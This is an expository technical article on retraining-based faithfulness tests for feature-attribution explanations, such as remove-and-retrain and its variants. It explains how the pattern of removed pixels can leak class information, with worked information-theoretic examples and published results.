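# Retraining-based tests of explanation faithfulness and how they leak information

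## What a faithfulness test measures and why some tests retrain the model

An explanation of a machine-learning model's decision is faithful when it accurately reports what the model relied on. Nobody can read a large model's true reasons directly, so researchers have devised tests to compare explanation methods. Most of these tests alter the parts of the input that the explanation points to and measure how the model's output changes. Retraining-based tests instead train a model again, either on the altered inputs or with the explanations as training material, and use its accuracy to judge the explanation. Retraining addresses one fault of tests that don't retrain, which is that the altered inputs are unlike those the model was trained on. But it also lets the new model learn the answer from the pattern of the explanation itself.

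### From scores to a mask

The explanations discussed here are mostly attributions, which score each feature of an input (a pixel, a word, a column in a table) by how much it mattered to the output. The explainer is the method that computes the scores, and the explained model is the model whose decisions need explaining.

*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared two image classifiers that both recognised horses well in PASCAL VOC 2007, a public collection of photographs. Its explainer passes the model's output score back through the layers until every pixel has a share. In a heatmap over a horse photograph, the shares for a deep neural network lay on the horse and rider. The shares for the other classifier, an older design, lay mostly on a small source tag in the lower left corner. About a fifth of the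 horse pictures had such a tag, which had gone unnoticed.

Explanations of text classifiers work the same way, but they score words instead of pixels. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, trained a classifier to separate newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it classified 94% of unseen posts correctly. Their explainer, LIME, repeatedly deletes random words from a post, records the classifier's output each time and fits a simple weighted sum to the results. A word's weight is its score. For one post, the important words included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with Christianity or atheism. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

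To choose which features to remove, the tester ranks them by score and takes the top k. In a post of 100 words with k = 10, the ten top-scoring words get a 1 and the other ninety get a 0. This string of ones and zeros is called the mask, and each input has its own. (Some papers write 1 for the features that stay in, which reverses the meaning in a removal test.) The mask omits the sizes of the scores, which is one reason testers repeat the test at several values of k. A removed pixel must also be replaced with something, perhaps the average colour or random noise. The rule for replacing it is called imputation.

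### Faithful is not the same as convincing

The heatmap with the lit-up corner was a good explanation of "horse", although most people shown it would probably call it a poor one. When Lapuschkin and colleagues cut the tag out, the older classifier's decision weakened markedly, while the neural network's hardly changed. When they pasted a tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari, the older classifier's answer switched from car to horse.

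Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, use "plausibility" to mean how convincing an explanation is to people, which is the quality this heatmap lacked. They imagine a judge who reads a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation for the model's reasoning. An explanation that is convincing but wrong may be the worst case. They conclude that human ratings should not be used to test faithfulness, because people who understood the model well enough to rate the explanation would not need one. They also rule out answer keys marked up by people, since those record what a model should have used.

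Testers have no ground truth to compare explanations with, so each test measures a proxy for faithfulness. These proxies rest on different assumptions and can give conflicting results. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis on the subject, still describes faithfulness as an open validation problem.

### Deleting the evidence

The most common stand-in is deletion. If an explanation has found the parts of the input that the model relied on, removing them should lower the model's score for its original answer. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, generalized this idea for images. They divided each picture into squares of 9 by 9 pixels, ranked the squares by heatmap score and overwrote them with random values, most relevant first. After each step they recorded how far the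 classifier's score for its original answer had fallen, and they rated the explainer by the average fall over all steps and pictures. They overwrote the first 100 squares, 15.7% of the image. They also ran the procedure with the squares in random order, because overwriting any part of a picture does some damage and an explainer's ranking has to produce a larger fall than a random one.

Two scores are standard for text. Comprehensiveness is a removal test that measures how much the model's confidence in its answer drops without the top-ranked words. Sufficiency is a keep test that measures how much confidence drops when only those words are left, so lower is better. For example, if confidence is 0.9 on the full text, 0.3 without the top-ranked words and 0.8 with only those words, comprehensiveness is 0.6 and sufficiency is 0.1. Researchers usually average both scores over several cut-offs,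 such as the top 5, 10, 20 and 50% of the words.

Deletion can mislead even when the resulting inputs look normal. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that it assumes the parts of an input contribute independently. If a film review contains both "awful" and "dreadful", deleting either word alone may not change the model's prediction. This redundancy can make a word look unimportant even though the model uses it.

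Retraining was introduced because models often fail on inputs unlike their training data, such as a photograph with thousands of grey pixels, regardless of what information was removed. This mismatch between training data and test data is called distribution shift. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, argue that a fall in accuracy may therefore reflect the unfamiliar look of the altered input as much as the lost evidence. When they blanked 90% of pixels at random, their original classifier's accuracy was 0.5%, while a classifier retrained on such images reached 63.53%.

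Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, dispute that form of the objection. They reply that for one particular trained model there is no ambiguity about the cause, since the tester replaced some features and the output changed. Asking what would have happened had the altered input been familiar is asking about another model. They still think deletion scores are misleading. Suppose a language model is trained to label single words as positive or negative, and a word is then "removed" by putting a special mask token in its place. The score compares the model's output for the word with its output for the token. Because the token never occurred in training, the second output depends largely on the model's random starting weights and other settings nobody meant to measure. On this view, the fall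 in output is a real fact about the explained model, but it should not be read as the amount of evidence lost.

Retraining-based tests remove the same features from the training data too, train a new model on what is left, and test that model. The new model has seen blanked pixels during training, so a drop in accuracy should mean that the removed pixels contained useful evidence.

### How much accuracy can tell about information

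What the retrained model has to work with is whatever the altered inputs still tell about the right label. Mutual information measures this in bits. Take two equally common classes, horse and no horse. Someone who has seen nothing lacks exactly one bit, the answer to a fair yes-or-no question. If one pixel were black in every horse picture and white in every other, it would supply the whole bit. A pixel whose colour had nothing to do with horses would supply none. In symbols,

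I(X; C) = H(C) − H(C | X),

where H(C) is the uncertainty about the class C at the start and H(C | X) is what remains, on average, after seeing the input X.

More information generally allows higher accuracy, but it does not fix the figure. For two equally common classes, Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, give the range open to the best possible classifier:

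(I + 1)/2 ≤ accuracy ≤ H₂⁻¹(1 − I).

Here H₂(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) is the uncertainty, in bits, of an event with probability p, and H₂⁻¹ turns an uncertainty back into a probability between ½ and 1. Half a bit allows anything from 75% to about 89%.

Two invented datasets, each with half a bit of information about the class, show how accuracy can reach either end of its possible range. In one, half the pictures identify the class with certainty and the other half are blank for both classes. A classifier gets the clear half right and guesses on the rest, so its accuracy is 75%. In the other, every picture carries a mark that is correct 89% of the time. Less information can even allow higher accuracy. A mark that is correct 85% of the time carries only about 0.39 bits, but it still gives higher accuracy than the half-blank dataset. *What are the Differences between Bayesian Classifiers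 and Mutual-Information Classifiers?* (2011) also notes that the two quantities have no one-to-one relation. Rong and colleagues still use one as a surrogate for the other, arguing that more information almost always brings higher accuracy. That seems reasonable for large gaps between explainers and risky for small ones.

In practice, the bounds also support firmer conclusions from high accuracy than from low accuracy. Low accuracy does not prove that the information was missing, because a real network may perform worse than the best possible classifier. But a model that is right 89% of the time on such a task must have received at least half a bit of information, although its accuracy does not show where in the altered input that information was.

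### Three questions in one number

Suppose a tester takes the heatmaps of the tag-reading horse classifier, greys out the corner in each image where the heatmap marks it, retrains, and finds that accuracy hardly drops. Under the usual rule, the explainer has failed. Yet the cutting experiment had already shown that the tag drove that classifier's decisions. The new model may have learned to recognise horses, which are still in the pictures, or it may have learned that a grey patch in the lower left corner means "horse". A single accuracy figure can therefore depend on what the explained model used, what the data contain, and what information the explanation itself carries, without separating the three.

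What a model uses can differ from what its data contain, because a dataset usually allows more than one way of getting the answers right. *AttributionLab* (2023) stresses that even perfect accuracy does not guarantee that a model has learned the features its designers had in mind. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) show that the difference affects Shapley values, which divide a prediction among the features according to what each adds when the features join one after another, averaged over every order. They trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist measurement, leaving out body mass index. Body mass index gets a Shapley value of zero if the calculation treats the features as independent, but it gets credit if the calculation accounts for the correlations in the data, even though it was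 not an input to the model.

Chen and colleagues think each answer suits some purposes. Someone refused a loan wants to know about the bank's model. In the experiment Chen and colleagues ran on loan data, resetting the features ranked highest by the version that ignores correlations lowered the predicted risk of default much faster than resetting those ranked highest by the version that respects them. A biologist looking for the genes behind a drug response wants to learn about the biology rather than about one fitted model. In a simulation with 40 causal genes among 1,000, the version that respects correlations found more of the true ones. The tension between these two aims remains, and *ExplainerPFN* (2026) calls it well known.

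Faithfulness concerns the model being explained, but a retrained network learns from the data, and the explained model affects the test only through the masks. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the retrained network has the same architecture but is not the same model. *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme* (Cai, Ardoin and colleagues, 2025) makes this difference central to its criticism, arguing that attribution reflects what a model has learned, which may differ from what can be learned from the data.

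An explanation can also be informative without describing the model's reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg invent a heatmap that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. People who use it make better decisions because they learn when to distrust the model, even though the highlighted tokens played no special part in any prediction. Their example concerns human readers, but a network trained on masks can also pick up this kind of signal. When the pattern of removed features reveals the class, this is called mask leakage.

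The tests that retrain fall into two families. One trains a new model on inputs with the top-ranked features removed, or with only those features kept. Cai and colleagues point out that removal requires the explainer to have found everything relevant to the task, while keeping requires only that the features it picked were influential. The other family trains a student model to imitate the explained model with the help of its explanations. This resembles an older exercise, forward simulation, in which people see an input and its explanation and try to predict the model's output, even when that output differs from the true label.

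## Running a remove-and-retrain test

The best-known retraining-based test is remove-and-retrain, or ROAR, which Hooker and colleagues designed for image classifiers. It is a removal test, so the tester prefers the explainer whose deletions worsen the retrained model's performance most. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, list later uses on text, graphs and time series. Hama, Mase and Owen (2022), in *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models*, used ROAR to compare two explainers for models that predict a number instead of a class.

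### The procedure

1. Train the explained model on the original data and save it.
2. Run the explainer on the saved model for every input, in the training set as well as the test set.
3. Within each input, rank the features by score and overwrite the top t per cent. Hooker and colleagues filled each removed pixel with the mean of its colour channel.
4. Train a new model of the same architecture on the altered training set, starting from random weights, and measure its accuracy on the altered test set.
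5. Repeat step 4 five times and average the results.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 for other values of t and plot accuracy against t.
7. Do the same with rankings that owe nothing to the explained model. Hooker and colleagues used a random ranking and a Sobel filter, a fixed formula that gives high scores to edges in a picture.

In a 224 by 224 pixel photograph, t = 10 means overwriting about 5,000 pixels. The explainer also needs a class to explain, usually the one the model predicts, and that choice can reveal the correct class. Hooker and colleagues tuned the training settings separately for each dataset but used the same settings for every explainer, so that no explainer gained from better tuning.

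### A dataset with a known ranking

Hooker and colleagues first checked the procedure on artificial data. Each example has 16 features, which they generated by

x = a·z/10 + d·η + ε/10, with y = 1 if z > 0 and y = 0 otherwise.

Here z is a hidden signal that determines the label y, η is a large disturbance, and ε is a small one. All three are drawn from a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1). The vectors a and d hold fixed weights, one per feature. Only the first four entries of a are nonzero, so four features carry the signal and the other twelve carry only noise. The model is linear and fitted by least squares.

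The experiment compared three rankings of 16 features: the correct one, a random one, and the correct one reversed, which puts the 12 noise features at the top. The reversed ranking should score very badly. Without retraining, it looked quite good because accuracy fell soon after the deletions began. With retraining, accuracy stayed level until 75% of the features were gone, when the noise features ran out and the deletions reached the signal.

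The formula shows why deleting a feature that is pure noise hurts a model without retraining. Ignoring ε, if feature 1 is z/10 + η and feature 5 is η alone, subtracting feature 5 from feature 1 leaves exactly z/10, so a linear model will give feature 5 a large negative weight. If the tester sets feature 5 to its mean of zero, the same model is left with z/10 + η, where the noise is ten times the signal, and it gets only about 53% of labels right. A retrained model can use another feature to cancel the noise. If feature 2 is −z/10 + η, subtracting it from feature 1 gives z/5.

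This demonstration is clear, but it doesn't obviously demonstrate faithfulness. The original model did use feature 5, so an explainer that ranked it highly would have been right about that model. The "correct" ranking in this example reflects which features in the data contain information about the label.

### Reading a fall, or the lack of one

When accuracy falls, Hooker and colleagues conclude that the removed inputs were very likely informative to the original model, which supports the ranking. When it doesn't fall, they offer two possible explanations. The original model may not have used those inputs, including when it couldn't exploit the form their information took, such as a curved relationship given to a linear model. In that case, the test has worked as intended. Alternatively, the inputs may be redundant, and accuracy will then hold until the last copy of the information is removed.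 They recommend testing at several levels of removal and looking for a sudden drop in accuracy.

Drawing a conclusion from a fall in accuracy requires assuming that the retrained model learns the same features as the original. In *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021) call this assumption the major limitation of such tests, and support it with findings that separate training runs of one architecture tend to learn similar features. These findings only partly support the assumption, because ROAR also changes the data between runs.

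The assumption is unsafe for models that use only some of their inputs, such as small decision trees and linear models trained with a penalty that pushes weights to zero. After retraining, the new model may use an input that the old one did not, and Hooker and colleagues warn that a random ranking can then appear to beat the best possible one. They advise blanking the unused inputs before retraining or, for the simplest trees, recomputing the attributions after every round. They consider ordinary neural networks and linear models safe because every input can contribute to a prediction.

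### Choosing the fill value

Hooker and colleagues argue that a fill value is uninformative only if the model has learned to treat it that way. If so, the fill colour should hardly matter once the model has retrained. Shah and colleagues found some support for this on the CIFAR-10 image dataset, where replacing the removed pixels with random noise instead of zeros left their results unchanged. They attribute this to every image getting the same treatment, whatever its class. But a fixed colour makes the filled positions easy to find, which allows mask leakage.

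Rong and colleagues tried two fills that are harder to spot. One estimates each missing pixel from its neighbours and adds a little noise. The other uses a generative network to fill the gaps. The network's images looked the most natural, but it added details that weren't in the originals, such as new patterns on a dog's coat, and produced visible flaws when 90% of the pixels were missing. It also needed training and tuning. The neighbour-based fill added only about 20% to ROAR's running time. It seems the better default for photographs, with a second run using mean fill if the results have to be comparable with older ones.

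### Removal levels and the shape of the curve

Hooker and colleagues removed 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90% of the pixels. Low levels can be nearly useless for telling explainers apart. On Food 101, a set of food photographs, one of their most successful explainers beat random removal by 1.4 percentage points at the 10% level and by 60 points at the 90% level. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information*, found that accuracy did not drop at all for three explainers until 70% of the pixels were removed. A tester who stopped at 50%, as Song and colleagues did to keep their results simple, would have seen no difference among those three. But at 90%, the new model is learning from pictures that are mostly fill, and its task has little in common with the original one.

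Some researchers reduce the curve to the area under it, where smaller is better. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) reports this area on CIFAR-10 for a new explainer, whose deletions brought accuracy down to about 30% at the 50% level. The area doesn't show where curves cross. In Hooker and colleagues' Food 101 results, one explainer lowers accuracy more than another at 10% and 30% deletion, but less from 50% on. The whole curve should therefore appear next to any summary of it.

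### Signed or squared scores

Many explainers give negative scores to features that count against the class. If the tester ranks features by signed score, these are removed last. Squaring the scores first moves strongly negative features to the top and gives the same ranking as taking absolute values.

Using signed or squared scores can change the verdict. Hooker and colleagues found that three basic explainers did worse than random removal with signed scores and slightly better than random with squared ones. In one case, squaring improved the result at the 90% level by more than 8 points. The choice has to be the same for every explainer in the comparison.

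### Removing or keeping

The keep test also has a retrained version, which Hooker and colleagues call keep-and-retrain, or KAR. They reported it only in an appendix and judged that it distinguished poorly between explainers because their scores were close together. That is a fair description of the results on ImageNet, a collection of over a million labelled photographs, but less so on Birdsnap, a collection of bird photographs. On Birdsnap, keeping the top 10% of pixels gave accuracies from 48 to 65%, depending on the explainer. Removing the top 90% gave a much wider range, from 5 to 65%.

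Cai and colleagues call the conclusion misleading. The comparison mixed explainers that give signed scores with explainers that square them, which they argue made the removal test look better at telling explainers apart than it is. When they treated scores consistently in their own experiments, the keep test separated the explainers well.

The two tests can also disagree about which explainer is best. Rong and colleagues ranked eight explainers on CIFAR-10 with both tests, using retraining and a fixed fill value, and found essentially no correlation between the rankings (−0.01). One explainer came last of four in the removal test and first in the keep test. A fill that was harder to spot brought the rankings much closer together, so the fixed fill probably caused much of the disagreement. Running both tests takes twice as much computation, but it shows which results hold in only one test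 and therefore need an explanation.

### Runs, architecture and starting weights

Two networks trained on the same data from different random weights will differ slightly in accuracy. Hooker and colleagues averaged five runs per setting and found little variation. The largest variance they reported was 1.32% on ImageNet. Even so, their smallest accuracy gaps, such as the 0.3 points between one explainer and random removal at the 10% level, are too small to interpret.

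All five runs also used attributions from a single saved model, so they capture random variation from retraining but not from the original training. Anyone who wants to recommend an explainer for more than one network should repeat the whole procedure with attributions from several trained models.

The new model usually has the same architecture as the explained model, because the test needs the two to learn alike. Shah and colleagues repeated their experiments with three more image architectures and varied the learning rate and other training settings, and their main findings held. Researchers more often choose starting weights for convenience. Song and colleagues started from a network already trained on ImageNet when they tested on a smaller set of bird photographs, because it converged faster. But such a network has already learned from intact photographs, so the retrained model doesn't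 depend only on what the altered images contain.

### What the original study found

Hooker and colleagues compared 18 rankings on ImageNet, Food 101 and Birdsnap. They ran both the removal test and the keep test at five levels, which required 180 altered versions of each dataset, or 540 in all. Every network was a ResNet-50, a standard image classifier at the time.

The test used three basic explainers. The plain gradient measures how much the class score would change if a pixel changed slightly. Integrated gradients adds up these gradients in 25 steps between a black image and the real one. Guided backpropagation computes a gradient but drops negative values as it passes back through the network. The test then applied three averaging schemes to each explainer. Each scheme computes one map for each of 15 copies of the image with random noise added. SmoothGrad takes the mean of the maps,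 SmoothGrad-Squared squares them before taking the mean, and VarGrad takes their variance.

The table gives the accuracy (%) of the retrained networks after removal of the top 90% of pixels. Lower figures count as better explanations.

| Ranking | ImageNet | Food 101 | Birdsnap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 76.68 | 84.54 | 66.65 |
| Random | 63.53 | 68.37 | 38.12 |
| Sobel edge filter | 65.94 | 69.58 | 44.33 |
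| Plain gradient | 66.75 | 78.36 | 56.08 |
| Integrated gradients | 68.20 | 80.87 | 60.30 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared (gradient) | 11.09 | 8.34 | 12.40 |
| VarGrad (gradient) | 10.41 | 15.69 | 9.23 |

Removing pixels at random lowered the ImageNet network's accuracy by only 13 points, so a retrained network can evidently still classify many photographs from a scattered tenth of their pixels.

The basic explainers did worse than random removal at almost every level, with a small exception for guided backpropagation on Birdsnap at 10%. They also did no better than the edge filter, which has no access to the network. Plain SmoothGrad, which many people prefer because its maps look cleaner, did worse still. With 90% of the pixels removed in SmoothGrad's order, the Food 101 network reached 83.14% accuracy, almost as high as on intact photographs. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad beat random removal by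 a wide margin on all three datasets. They worked best with the plain gradient on ImageNet and Food 101, and with guided backpropagation on Birdsnap.

SmoothGrad's result on Food 101 should have raised suspicion. A network retrained on a random tenth of the pixels reached 68% accuracy, while one retrained on the tenth that SmoothGrad ranked least important reached 83%. Either SmoothGrad ranks the pixels almost backwards, or the second network was also using the pattern of blanked-out pixels to classify the images.

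SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad may have won for a reason that has little to do with the explained model. Hooker and colleagues noticed that these two seemed to remove whole objects, while the other explainers spread their deletions over the picture. A scattered random ranking is a weak control for an explainer that deletes in solid patches. Song and colleagues removed half of each bird photograph in their collection at random, without using any information about a model. Accuracy was 71% when they removed scattered pixels and 28% when they removed a single rectangle. A tester should therefore add a random-rectangle control, particularly for explainers with smooth or blocky maps.

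### Comparing the top with the bottom

ROAR on its own measures only what remains after the top-ranked features have gone. Shah and colleagues wanted to know whether highly ranked features are more useful than low-ranked ones, and built a variant called DiffROAR to compare the two directly. For an architecture M and a rule A that picks features, they define predictive power as the best accuracy that a model of type M can reach when it sees only the picked features. The score at level k is then

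DiffROAR(k) = PredPower(top k%) − PredPower(bottom k%).

To estimate the score, the researchers train a model, compute its attributions, and make two copies of the data, one keeping only the top k per cent of each image and the other only the bottom k per cent, with k ranging from 5 to 100. They retrain on each copy, subtract the second accuracy from the first, and average over five runs. A positive score means that the ranking runs in the right direction, from more to less informative pixels, and a random ranking has an expected score of zero. Both copies have the same number of pixels replaced with the same fill, so damage common to both cancels out. Leakage may not cancel, because the two masks have different shapes.

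The test was applied to plain gradients, ranked by absolute value. For standard ResNets on CIFAR-10 and a ten-class version of ImageNet, the scores were negative at levels below about 40%, meaning that the pixels with the largest gradients were less useful to a new network than those with the smallest. Scores for simpler networks were positive on photographs of house numbers and near zero on pictures of clothing.

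The scores were positive throughout for networks given adversarial training, which uses images with small changes designed to cause mistakes. On CIFAR-10 at the 20% level, three other standard architectures scored about −5, 2 and 1 points after ordinary training and about 15 after adversarial training. When Shah and colleagues skipped the retraining, the difference between ordinary and adversarial training persisted for ResNets but not for the simpler networks, which scored positively after both. They took this inconsistency as a reason to retrain.

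The same subtraction works on the figures of Hooker and colleagues, since keeping the top 10% of pixels leaves the top tenth and removing the top 90% leaves the bottom tenth. For integrated gradients on ImageNet, a new network reached 70.4% accuracy with the top tenth and 68.2% with the bottom tenth. The difference of about 2 points means the ranking is weakly correct, even though ROAR placed it below random. Both tenths gave higher accuracy than a random tenth, which gave about 63.5%. That is odd if only the remaining pixel values matter, and mask leakage is a plausible reason.

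SmoothGrad-Squared on the plain gradient gets 63.3 − 11.1, or about 52 points. The difference is large almost entirely because the second figure is so low. The top tenth of pixels was no more useful than a random tenth, while the bottom tenth was nearly worthless. The explainer was very good at identifying parts of a photograph that don't matter, which is a different task from finding the few pixels that do. Testers who report DiffROAR should therefore give both accuracies as well as their difference.

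### The cost in computation

Five runs on each of 540 altered datasets means training 2,700 networks, 900 of them on ImageNet. Few groups have attempted anything similar since. Khakzar, Baselizadeh and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning*, tested eight explainers at five levels with three runs each. This required 120 retrainings per dataset, so they left out ImageNet. Zhang and colleagues ran most of their experiments on ImageNet but used CIFAR-10 for ROAR. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) still describes ROAR as computationally demanding and confined to small scale, but also rates it among the more defensible tests of faithfulness.

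Rong and colleagues timed the procedure on CIFAR-10 with a single graphics card. Testing one explainer took 3,903 seconds, just over an hour, compared with 33 seconds for their own test, which requires no retraining. An hour is manageable, but the total time grows with the number of explainers and the size of the images. To repeat their comparison on Food 101, they trained more than 1,000 networks.

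Computing the attributions can also take a lot of computation, because the explainer has to process the whole training set. SmoothGrad-Squared applied to integrated gradients needs 15 × 25 = 375 gradient computations per image, or about 480 million for the ImageNet training set. Zhang and colleagues' explainer takes 24 seconds per image of the usual size, so one graphics card would need almost a year to process that training set before retraining could begin.

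The tester can save compute by fine-tuning the explained model on the altered data instead of training a new one from random weights. Cai and colleagues include versions that update the whole network and versions that update only its final classifying layer. Updating only the final layer defeats part of the purpose of retraining, because the layers that process the pixels never adapt to the altered images.

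## How the pattern of removed features reveals the class

Mask leakage probably explains why a retrained network did so well on food photographs with 90% of their pixels removed in the order SmoothGrad ranked them. Rong and colleagues worked out how the leak affects the score, then proposed a way of filling in the removed pixels that makes them hard to detect.

### Splitting the score into its parts

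C denotes the class, M the mask, and x′ the altered image after filling. The retrained model's only input is x′, so the accuracy it can reach depends on I(C; x′), the information x′ contains about the class.

Someone who has both the mask and the altered image can add up their information about the class in either order:

I(C; M, x′) = I(C; M) + I(C; x′ | M)

I(C; M, x′) = I(C; x′) + I(C; M | x′)

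The vertical bar means "for someone who already knows". The first line starts with the mask and adds whatever the image still contributes. The second starts with the image and adds whatever the mask still contributes. The totals are equal, so

I(C; x′) = I(C; x′ | M) + I(C; M) − I(C; M | x′).

Rong and colleagues derive the same identity by a slightly different route and call the three terms on the right feature information, mask information and the mitigator. Feature information, which the tester wants to measure, is what the pixel values add about the class for someone who already knows the mask. Mask information is what the pattern of removed pixels alone reveals about the class. The mitigator is what the mask would still add for someone who had seen the altered image, and it cancels some or all of the mask information.

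The mitigator vanishes when the fill is recognisable. Suppose every removed pixel gets a colour that occurs nowhere else. Anyone can then rebuild the mask by marking the pixels of that colour, which leaves no uncertainty about it: H(M | x′) = 0. The mask can't add more about the class than there was left to learn about the mask itself, so

0 ≤ I(C; M | x′) ≤ H(M | x′) = 0.

The retrained model then receives all the mask information as well as the feature information. The best possible classifier therefore does at least as well on the altered images as it could on the masks alone, no matter how thoroughly the explainer has found the evidence.

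One weakness of the split is that feature information includes only what the pixels add to what the mask already reveals, so any class information found in both is attributed to the mask. A feature term of zero therefore doesn't prove that the remaining pixels contained no information about the class.

### A hole worth one bit

Rong and colleagues illustrate the leak with a task whose two classes are "object on the left" and "object on the right". Suppose the two classes are equally common, so the class carries one bit of information. Suppose also that the background contains no clue to the class. The explained model solves the task by finding the object. A perfect explainer marks exactly the object's pixels, and the tester paints them grey.

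The mask now has a patch on one side or the other, which fully reveals the class, so the mask information is 1 bit. The background adds no information about the class, so the feature information is 0. The grey patch is easy to see, so the mitigator is also 0. The retrained model therefore has one bit of information, and by the lower bound given earlier, its accuracy is at least (1 + 1)/2, or 100%, which it can reach just by locating the grey patch. A removal test gives higher scores for larger falls in accuracy, but accuracy doesn't fall here, so the perfect explanation gets the worst possible score. An explanation that marks a few random pixels gets the same score because it leaves the object visible.

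If the fill matches the background so well that nobody can tell where the object was, the mask still carries one bit of information about the class, but the altered image no longer reveals that bit. Someone who had seen only the altered image would learn the whole bit from the mask, so the mitigator rises to 1 and cancels the leak.

| Fill | Feature information | Mask information | Mitigator | Left for the retrained model | Best accuracy |
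|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grey | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 bit | 100% |
| Indistinguishable from the background | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 bits | 50% |

The identity also holds for the keep test, where the leak again raises accuracy. Because a keep test rewards high accuracy, the leak improves an explanation's score there instead of lowering it. Rong and colleagues imagine an explainer that blanks out pixels from the top of the picture for one class and from the bottom for the other, whatever the picture shows. The retrained model can tell the classes apart by the position of the blank band, so the explainer gets a perfect score in the keep test without identifying any important features. It would rightly score badly in the removal test, but so does the perfect explainer in the left-or-right task.

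An explainer that outlines objects produces masks that differ by class, so the masks can reveal the class even if nobody designed them to. Explainers that are themselves trained can also learn to encode the class in the mask.

### Classifying masks without pictures

To find out how much real masks reveal, Rong and colleagues trained a network on masks alone. They started with a ResNet-18, a small image classifier, that got 84.5% of CIFAR-10 test images right. They explained its decisions with eight explainers: integrated gradients and guided backpropagation, each on its own and with the three averaging schemes that Hooker and colleagues had used. They then trained a second ResNet-18 to predict the class from the masks, which record only whether each pixel was removed. For integrated gradients with SmoothGrad, it reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 10% for guessing among the ten classes.

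A leak also requires that the retrained network can detect which pixels were removed. The researchers filled the removed pixels with the dataset's mean colour and trained a detector with three convolutional layers to classify each pixel as original or filled in. It made almost no mistakes. With a fixed colour, the mitigator is therefore close to zero, and almost all of the mask information enters the score.

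The ROAR results for the same explainer fit this account. Retrained accuracy was 74.9% after removing the top 10% of pixels and 75.0% after removing the top 50%. This is easier to explain if much of the score comes from the mask than if the score measures the evidence left in the picture. The network given only masks even did slightly better than the ones given both the mask and the remaining pixels, which can happen because real networks don't extract everything their inputs contain.

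The experiment by Rong and colleagues shows that the masks would have been enough to classify most images, but not that the retrained networks used them. It therefore doesn't fully support their conclusion that feature values do not play an important role in the evaluation. A tester can still learn a lot from repeating the experiment. If a network trained on masks alone is nearly as accurate as one retrained on the altered images, the tester can infer little about the removed evidence from the ROAR score.

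Cai and colleagues instead attribute such high accuracies to signed scores. They removed 90% of the pixels from MNIST images of handwritten digits, in the order given by integrated gradients. Retrained accuracy was 97.0% when the top-ranked pixels were removed first and 99.0% when the lowest-ranked were removed first, compared with 78.6% for random removal. Negatively scored pixels, which a removal test deletes last, often lie on the object. For example, the negatively scored pixels of one 7 form a 1, and those of one 9 form a 4.

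Ranking pixels by absolute value eliminates this effect, and in one example it brought accuracy 6% below that of random removal. This is good evidence that the sign matters, but it doesn't rule out mask leakage, because a new ranking also produces new masks. For the 7, the two explanations are nearly the same, because the signs determine which pixels stay and the network can then recognise the class from where those pixels are. Training a network on the masks alone, before and after the switch to absolute values, would help separate the two explanations.

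### Leaks in models that nobody retrained

The shape of a removed region can also reveal the class to a model that never trained on altered images. Balasubramanian and Feizi (2022), in *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks*, took ImageNet photographs that a ResNet-50 had classified correctly and blanked out the labelled object along its outline. To isolate the effect of the shape, they also cut each mask into quarters and moved each quarter to the opposite corner. The broken mask has the same area and colour as the intact one but not the object's outline. A larger drop in accuracy from the broken mask to the intact one means the model gains less from the shape.

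For sunglasses and obelisks, that drop was much smaller with black or grey fill than with a method designed to hide the mask. For T-shirts, the shirt-shaped hole could even give higher accuracy than the broken one. The fill colour also hinted at the class, since many sunglasses are black and obelisks are generally grey. It could also mislead the model, which often classified pictures of prairie grouse as "black grouse" when the bird was blacked out.

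Their own method, layer masking, runs a convolutional network on only the visible part of the image. It reapplies the mask at every layer and pads the edges of the hole with averages of the neighbouring values. Of the methods they compared on the ordinary ResNet-50, layer masking had the lowest average accuracy with object-shaped holes and the highest with broken masks, as one would expect if the shape reveals little about the class. They also tested a network trained partly on images with grey patches, which handled missing regions much better but still relied on the shape of the hole for some classes, including sunglasses. Retraining also makes a network familiar with holes, so it addresses distribution shift but does not stop the shape of the hole from revealing the class.

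### Filling a hole from its neighbours

The ideal fill would make the altered image and the mask independent. Rong and colleagues point out that this is impossible in general, because if both contain information about the class, they have at least that information in common. They settle for a fill under which the altered image gives no clue to the mask among pictures of the same class, and almost none overall. Then

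I(C; M) − I(C; M | x′) = I(x′; M) − I(x′; M | C) ≈ 0,

so the mitigator cancels the mask information and the score is close to the feature information.

The practical version, called noisy linear imputation, sets each missing pixel to a weighted mean of the eight pixels around it. The four direct neighbours get a weight of 1/6 each and the four diagonal ones 1/12 each. If the direct neighbours average 0.6 and the diagonal ones 0.3, the fill value is 4 × 0.6/6 + 4 × 0.3/12 = 0.5. When adjacent pixels are missing, their equations include each other as unknowns, so the method solves all the equations together. It then adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, because otherwise a network could find the filled-in pixels by checking which ones were exact weighted means of their neighbours.

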